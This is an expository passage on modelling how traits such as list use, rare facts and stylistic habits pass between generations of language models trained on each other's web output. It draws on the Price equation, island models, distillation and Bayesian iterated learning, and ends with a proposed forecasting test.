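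The form of the regression also matters. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, equations of this type can have too few or too many terms, like other statistical models. Suppose B wrote 80 percent of the pool and A and C wrote 10 percent each. The covariance would be zero, so a straight line would miss the strong selection for B, the model in the middle. Applying the Price equation to each model's squared distance from the mean would reveal it, since the average squared distance falls from 0.06 to 0.018 when the models are weighted by output.

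The change in one generation also can't be used to predict the next. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the Price equation tracks only the average trait, while the next step depends on the full distribution. Under the assumptions of the three-model example, every new model has a trait of exactly 0.3875, so selection is zero in the next generation regardless of which models write most of the pool. The average then rises to about 0.397 because human text is at 0.4, whereas repeating the first change would have lowered it to 0.275.

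*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes the usual core requirements for natural selection as variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The example has all three for one generation and then has no variation left. Real models would keep some variation because developers use different private data, filters and post-training. A forecast would need to include how much variation those choices restore in each generation and how the new models' traits affect how much text they write.

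## When a population average can replace a lineage map

A population average can replace the lineage map without any loss if every child has the same ancestry weights, which makes all the rows of the map identical. Let a_j be the weight of earlier model j in each of those rows. If a new model takes a share α of its training text from the pool and copies its training text faithfully, its trait is

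z_i′ = (1 − α)h + α Σ_j a_j z_j

where h is again the trait value of human text. The sum is the same for every child, so one number, the average of the earlier models' traits weighted by a_j, does the work of the whole map. If developers all draw at random from one pool, the weights a_j are the output shares s_j and that number is the pool mean.

No weaker condition works for every trait, because two children with different weights for model A will differ in any habit that only A has. But for a single trait, the children's weights can differ as long as they produce the same weighted average, which always happens if the earlier models don't differ in that trait. Wei and colleagues prove a version of this for whole models. If all the models have the same real data and have learned the same distribution from it, training on one another's output can leave them unchanged, no matter which models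 train on which.

Rows that are nearly identical are often good enough. If child i's row differs from the output shares, its trait differs from the forecast based on the pool mean by

α Σ_j (a_ij − s_j) z_j

In the earlier example, models A, B and C use lists on 20, 50 and 80 percent of their pages and wrote 60, 30 and 10 percent of the pool. With α at 25 percent, a child with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 uses lists 0.75 percentage points less often than the pool mean predicts. A child with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 uses them 5.6 points more often. The first error would be hard to notice, but the second could matter.

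Forecasting the average of all the children is easier than forecasting each one, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the rows average to the output shares, the pool mean correctly predicts the children's average even when it is wrong for every child.

Child models with identical rows can still differ, because their developers have private data. Vu and colleagues use the term "homogenisation" only when the models also draw equally on all the original human datasets, including those their developers never had.

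### Adding a known parent

Many models have at least one ancestor that somebody could name, such as the previous version from the same company. The derivation below adds one such traceable parent to the shared pool. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real models. Suppose that model i's successor gets a share λ of its trait from model i, a share α from the pool and the rest from human text:

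z_i′ = (1 − α − λ)h + λz_i + αm + noise

Here m is the pool mean, and the noise covers everything else that affects the new model. It averages zero and is independent for each model. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the formula by Wei and colleagues, which was a ratio of synthetic to real data.)

With λ at 0.5, α at 0.25 and the same output shares as before, the lineage map is:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
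|---|---|---|---|
| **Successor of A** | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| **Successor of B** | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| **Successor of C** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The rows are no longer identical, but within each column the entries are the same except the one on the diagonal. We can therefore reconstruct the whole map from the output shares, α, λ, and the name of each model's parent.

To see how long a difference between two models lasts, subtract one successor's equation from another's. The human text and the pool mean cancel, which leaves

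z_i′ − z_k′ = λ(z_i − z_k) + noise

So the gap shrinks to a fraction λ of its size each generation. If every model's trait instead rises by the same amount, the pool mean rises by that amount too. The shift then reaches each successor through both its parent and the pool, so a fraction α + λ of it remains.

With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.25, 12.5 percent of a gap between two models remains after three generations, compared with 42 percent of a pool-wide shift. For example, if A and C start 60 points apart in their use of lists, and people use lists on 40 percent of their pages, the first successors of A and C use them on about 29 and 59 percent. After three generations, the gap is 7.5 points. If all three models had started 20 points higher, their descendants would still be 8.4 points higher after three generations.

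In this model, a developer who knows the parent's trait gains nothing from knowing the grandparent's, because the parent's trait already reflects any influence from earlier ancestors. A record of immediate parents is therefore enough, provided that someone has measured their traits.

The noise limits how much knowing a model's parent helps predict the model's trait. In a large population that has reached a steady state, the parent's trait explains a fraction λ² of the variance between models of the same generation. That fraction is 1 percent if λ is 0.1, 25 percent if λ is 0.5, and 81 percent if λ is 0.9, as it might be for a light fine-tune.

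Population geneticists have long modeled ancestry in the same way, as a mix of local parents and a common pool. In Sewall Wright's island model, most of an island's inhabitants descend from the previous generation on that island, and a few are migrants. Because the migrants are drawn from the species as a whole, there is no need to record which island each one came from.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the island model to recursive training. Each new model trains on n samples of its parent's output and m real examples, the equivalent of migrants. Diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. If m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its value in the real data. One real example per generation therefore keeps about two-thirds of the diversity, and ten keep about 95 percent, however large n is.

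This result is compatible with the mixed model, in which only the shares α and λ matter, because the two describe different things. The share of migrants determines how fast an island's average moves towards the species average, while their number determines how much variety the island loses by chance. The mixed model follows averages and treats chance as noise. That is reasonable for a common habit in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but much less so for a fact that appears on a few pages.

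### Parents that developers choose

The pool mean fails most obviously in deliberate distillation. Microsoft's Orca, one of Wei and colleagues' examples, was fine-tuned on answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote to a large set of instructions. A forecast of Orca's style based on the average web page would leave out its two most important parents. The smallest fix is to add a traceable-parent term for each documented teacher, so that λz_i becomes a weighted sum of the teachers' traits.

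A developer that reuses old synthetic data needs a slightly different entry. According to Vu and colleagues, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, two small models from Microsoft, both trained on synthetic "textbook" data. The model that wrote those textbooks is a direct parent of both. Treating Phi-1.5 as the only link between the textbook writer and Phi-2 would wrongly shrink the writer's influence by a factor of λ, because Phi-2 also trained on the textbooks directly. The writer of a reused dataset should therefore count as a parent in every generation that trains on it.

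Reused human data can be mistaken for inheritance. Suppose two companies keep using their own human text, with trait values h_i and h_k. The gap between their models then settles at

(1 − α/(1 − λ)) × (h_i − h_k)

With the same values of α and λ as before, half the difference between the companies' human data remains permanently. A researcher who sees that each company's new models resemble its old ones could attribute all of the resemblance to descent and overestimate λ. Adding a constant for each developer would help separate the effect of descent from that of the human data.

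Bacteria also inherit in a mixed way. A cell gets most of its genes from its parent cell, but it can also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, so two genes in the same cell can have different family trees. This is why many biologists doubt that a single tree can represent the history of bacteria. A common compromise is to build a tree from a core set of genes that rarely move between species and to study the mobile genes separately. The equivalent for language models would be to use a family tree for traits that pass through copied weights or deliberate distillation, and a pool for traits that pass through the web.

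Gilestro's merging experiment shows how much the choice of parent can matter. Three lines of a small Qwen model each learned a new skill in every generation for six generations. Lines that never merged ended with an average accuracy of about 80 percent over the six skills. Lines that merged with a model from another line in each generation ended at 27 percent, while lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 66 percent. No one could have predicted this difference from an average over all the models. However, merging averages the models' weights, which can damage skills in ways that training on a mixture of web pages doesn't. The result therefore supports a separate term for merged parents but is little evidence about the shared pool.

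### Different languages, sites and dates

Developers who filter the same crawl differently can end up with different synthetic shares, different parents, or both. Visokay and colleagues found that model-written text is more common on English-language pages than on pages in other languages. If the same chatbots wrote in all languages in the same proportions, filtering by language would change only the synthetic share, α, and a developer could keep using one pool mean. The rows of the map change only if the mix of chatbots varies by language or kind of site.

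When the rows do change, the smallest repair is to divide the models into groups with their own pools. Take the equal groups of English and Chinese models again, which get 95 percent of their pool text from their own group and 5 percent from the other. A gap between the two groups' averages shrinks in each generation to

λ + α(0.95 − 0.05)

of its size, or 0.725 with the same α and λ. After three generations, 38 percent of a gap between the languages remains, almost as much as of a pool-wide shift, while a gap between two models in the same language is down to 12.5 percent. A single pool mean would therefore miss a difference that lasts about as long as anything in the population.

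Differences last longest between weakly linked parts of a network, so the best groups are those with the fewest links between them. These may not be the easiest groups to name. For instance, if hidden signals pass only between models that share a base model, traits carried by those signals would need a separate pool for each base model, whatever language the models write in.

Each group needs enough text for a reliable estimate of its mean, which limits how many groups we can use. If we kept dividing until every child had its own pool, we would be back to a complete lineage map.

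Dates also divide models into groups. Vu and colleagues assume that only the latest models write the pool, but a real crawl also contains pages written by older models. Two models released in the same month can also have corpora that end a year apart. Using a separate pool mean for each year solves this if the developer knows how much of the corpus comes from each year.

Older text in the pool makes a population slower both to pick up a shift and to lose it. Suppose half the pool comes from the latest generation and half from the one before. If all the current models shift together, the next generation gets 62.5 percent of the shift instead of 75 percent, because half the pool predates it. In later generations, older pages that carry the shift help sustain it. After ten generations, about 7.3 percent remains, compared with 5.6 percent if the pool contained only the latest generation's text.

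### A few dominant models

A properly weighted average still works when some models dominate the pool, because their dominance doesn't make the rows differ. But it makes it risky to assume that the pool mean is smooth and that no single developer can change it.

The effective number of parents measures this risk. For output shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is

1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 2.2

If each model's trait varies independently by chance with variance v, the variance of the pool mean is v divided by the effective number of parents. Chance differences would almost disappear from the average with 1,000 equal contributors, but nearly half the variance would remain with 2.2 effective parents.

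A pool can contain text from many models but have few effective parents. Suppose A wrote 60 percent of the pool, B wrote 30 percent, and 98 other models shared the remaining 10 percent equally. The effective number of parents, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, is only 2.2 for these 100 models. Hodel and West use a different index, Hill-Shannon diversity, which is based on the logarithms of the shares and gives about 2.5 for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two indices agree when all the shares are equal, but only the one based on squares gives the variance of the pool mean. Both treat the models as unrelated, so if B were distilled from A, the real number of independent parents would be smaller than either value.

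The repair is to take the largest model out of the average and follow it separately:

m = s_A z_A + (1 − s_A) m_rest

where m_rest is the average in the rest of the pool. If A's developer changed its post-training so that A used lists on 20 more percentage points of its pages, the pool mean would rise by 12 points and every new model's use of lists by 3. A forecaster who knew about the change could allow for it before the pages reached a crawl.

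A dominant model's identity matters as well as its size, because populations that Liu and Han built with the same effective number of parents drifted at different speeds.

Output shares can also depend on the trait itself, which is selection in the Price equation, and the next pool mean then depends on how much the models vary. Suppose three models use lists on 20, 50 and 80 percent of their pages, and people choose models partly by how much they use lists, so that a model with lists on a fraction z_j of its pages has relative output 1 + (z_j − 0.5). The next pool mean is 56 percent. If the models instead used lists on 45, 50 and 55 percent of their pages, it would be only 50.2 percent. The plain average is 50 percent in both cases, so it isn't enough to forecast the next pool mean. The full distribution of traits is enough, as long as people's preferences stay the same.

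### Rare facts and blended parents

Before biologists understood genes, many thought offspring were a blend of their parents. Gilestro recounts the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin that, if inheritance worked this way, each cross would halve the effect of a rare useful variant, and it would disappear before selection could spread it. This doesn't happen with genes because a child inherits a gene whole or not at all.

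A pool mean gives every earlier model equal weight. Suppose one earlier model in ten states a certain fact, on one page in 10,000. The rate in the pool is then one page in 100,000. The expected number of pages with the fact in a new model's training text would be the same whether the text came from the whole pool or from one earlier model chosen at random.

But the probability of getting at least one such page can differ greatly. The table assumes that the new model trains on randomly drawn pages.

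| Pages from earlier models | Chance of seeing the fact, one random parent | Chance of seeing the fact, whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 9.9% | 39% |

With 100 pages, the fact is practically as likely to be passed on whether the text comes from one parent or ten, as Gilestro proves for very rare items. Using ten parents makes it ten times as likely that some parent has the fact, but it also makes the fact ten times as rare in the mixture. With 50,000 pages, a single parent that has the fact will almost certainly pass it on, so taking text from all ten makes the fact much more likely to survive. The pool mean is one in 100,000 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A forecaster also needs to know how the fact is distributed over the models and how many pages each new model takes from them.

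Gilestro notes that Jenkin's argument fails if mutation keeps producing the variant. This also matters for language models because people can keep putting a fact back on the web, though they have to do so often enough for it to reach each new corpus.

Researchers who study human culture also use blending models, for traits such as accents that a person can pick up from several people. If each child averages its own random set of N equally weighted parents, the variance between children is 1/N of the variance between parents. If the variance is to stay the same from one generation to the next, the rest has to come from copying errors or, for language models, from developers' different choices.

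Averages can also fail when a behaviour needs a minimum number of examples. Gilestro cites evidence that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones train on far more text. Suppose the threshold is exactly 250 documents and corpora contain an average of 200 such documents. No model learns the behaviour if every corpus has 200, but half the models learn it if half the corpora have 400 and the rest have none.

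### When learners must choose

Language change among people is a well-studied example of a trait with a tipping point. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, analysed learners who start with expectations about which grammar is likely, hear a few sentences, and update by Bayes' rule. In a chain where each learner has one teacher and picks a grammar in proportion to its updated probability, how often each grammar is used eventually matches the learners' initial expectations. If learners initially give one grammar a 60 percent chance, they use it 60 percent of the time in the long run, whichever grammar the chain started with.

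Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, changed the number of teachers. Each learner heard three utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and then chose one of two grammars. Speakers produced an utterance of the wrong type 5 percent of the time. A learner who heard two utterances that fit grammar 0 and one that fit grammar 1 picked grammar 0 about 97 percent of the time, so a small majority grew. In Smith's equations, grammar 0 ends up with 98 percent of the population if it starts with more than about 44.65 percent, and with about 3 percent if it starts with less.

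Every learner in Smith's model draws on the whole population in the same way, so the rows of the lineage map are identical apart from sampling error. With two grammars, the proportion of people using grammar 0 describes the whole distribution, so that average is enough for a forecast. But the forecaster has to apply the actual learning rule to it, because a one-point change in the population does not always have the same effect on the next generation. Smith found similar tipping behaviour with 27 grammars, where one average would no longer describe the population.

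Smith's results also make it unsafe to predict how a population will behave from a single chain of learners. Dediu (2009) likewise found that two kinds of Bayesian learner, those who sample a grammar from the updated probabilities and those who always take the most probable one, differ sharply in chains where each learner has one teacher, but that this difference disappears in more complex populations.

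The tipping point depends on learners having to choose one grammar. *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers* let learners acquire several. When learners expected strongly enough that the people around them spoke different languages, their initial expectations shaped the outcome again, as they do in a chain.

A base model is closer to these multilingual learners, since it can reproduce a mixture of British and American spelling in roughly the proportions of its training text. But the way people use it can bring the tipping point back. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two interchangeable words, so a word with a 55 percent probability appears about 60 percent of the time in the model's output. If each new model trained only on such output, the word would reach 83 percent in the third generation's output, while a word that started at 45 percent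 would fall to 17. Post-training that rewards one consistent style could have a similar effect. For traits like these, the average of the models' own probabilities is a poor substitute for the rate in their published output.

### Stubborn models and imitative people

Averages can also mislead when some models respond more strongly to the pool than others. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners who started with different expectations. The most strongly biased learners had a disproportionate influence, so the result did not reflect the average expectation.

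The same thing can happen in a linear model. Suppose two language models write equal shares of the pool. One gets 90 percent of its trait from the pool and 10 percent from its developer's own data, where the trait value is 0. The other gets 10 percent from the pool and 90 percent from its developer's data, where the value is 1. The pool mean settles at 0.9. A forecaster who replaced both with an average model, which takes half its trait from the pool and half from data with a value of 0.5, would predict 0.5. The forecaster can fix this error by using each model's own percentages and data value. This doesn't require a record of which model descends from which, because both draw on the same pool.

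A different problem arises when people imitate chatbots, because h is no longer independent of the models. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) reviews evidence that this happens with individual words. Words strongly characteristic of ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. In a randomised experiment, people who encountered a word in a conversation with an AI were more likely to use it afterwards. According to the review, this evidence doesn't establish convergence across a whole population of speakers.

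To include imitation, we can treat people as another group with its own pool. Suppose human text moves a fraction κ of the way from its original value to the pool mean. The part of a pool-wide shift that survives each generation rises from α + λ to

α + λ + κ(1 − α − λ)

With κ at 0.1, a pool-wide shift keeps 0.775 of its size each generation instead of 0.75, so 47 percent of it remains after three generations instead of 42 percent. Gaps between models still shrink by a factor of λ each generation, because all the models are trained on the same changed human text. If people copied everything, with κ at 1, a pool-wide shift would never fade, and adding more new human writing to a corpus wouldn't help.

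### A forecasting test

The Price equation holds even for a false lineage map, but forecasts made from a false map can be wrong. Researchers could therefore test whether a population average is an adequate substitute for a lineage map by using the average to predict the traits of new models before measuring them.

To test whether the pool mean can replace a lineage map, researchers would choose a trait, such as the use of lists, and collect models with known training cutoffs and at least some documented parents. They would forecast each model's trait from the pool mean at its cutoff, from the traits of its documented parents, and from both. They would fit the forecast weights on older models, fix them, and compare the squared errors on newer ones. All the forecasts should cover the same models, because those with documented parents are probably not typical.

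The table uses the mixed model, with α at 0.25, to estimate each forecast's expected squared error relative to that of the forecast using both sources. The estimates assume a large population in which the pool mean varies as much over time as the models vary at any one time. They leave out surprises that affect all new models at once, which would add the same amount to every error.

| Forecast based on | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
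|---|---|---|
| Pool alone | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Known parents alone | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When λ is 0.5, known parents alone predict a new model's trait almost as well as the parents and the pool together, even though the pool supplies a quarter of that trait. This is because a parent's trait already reflects the population. A small improvement from adding the pool therefore wouldn't prove that the pool has little influence. When λ is 0.1, the pool alone predicts nearly as well as both, so a lineage map would hardly be worth making for that trait.

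With λ at 0.5, the test would need about 60 models for the difference between the pool alone and the pool plus known parents to be twice its standard error. Separating known parents alone from the two together would take about 400. The models would also have to be trained on crawls from many different dates, since all models trained on one crawl share a single pool mean.

Researchers should measure the pool mean in crawled pages rather than in chatbot conversations, which contain habits that people remove before publishing. They should also include the trait's average in recent human text in their forecasts, so that they don't attribute to the pool a fashion that people started. They could check whether the recorded parents matter by shuffling them among models from the same developer and period. If the forecasts get no worse, the record adds nothing beyond the developer's name and the date.

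A small training experiment could show whether a model got its trait from the pool or from its parents. Good forecasts can't prove this, since both could reflect a cause that nobody measured. Researchers could invent two habits absent from human text, plant one in a teacher model and the other in a shared pool, and train new models on different amounts of text from each. The frequency of each habit in the new models would then provide separate estimates of λ and α for that kind of trait. Repeating the experiment with an invented fact that appears in only a few documents would show whether the same weights work for something rare.
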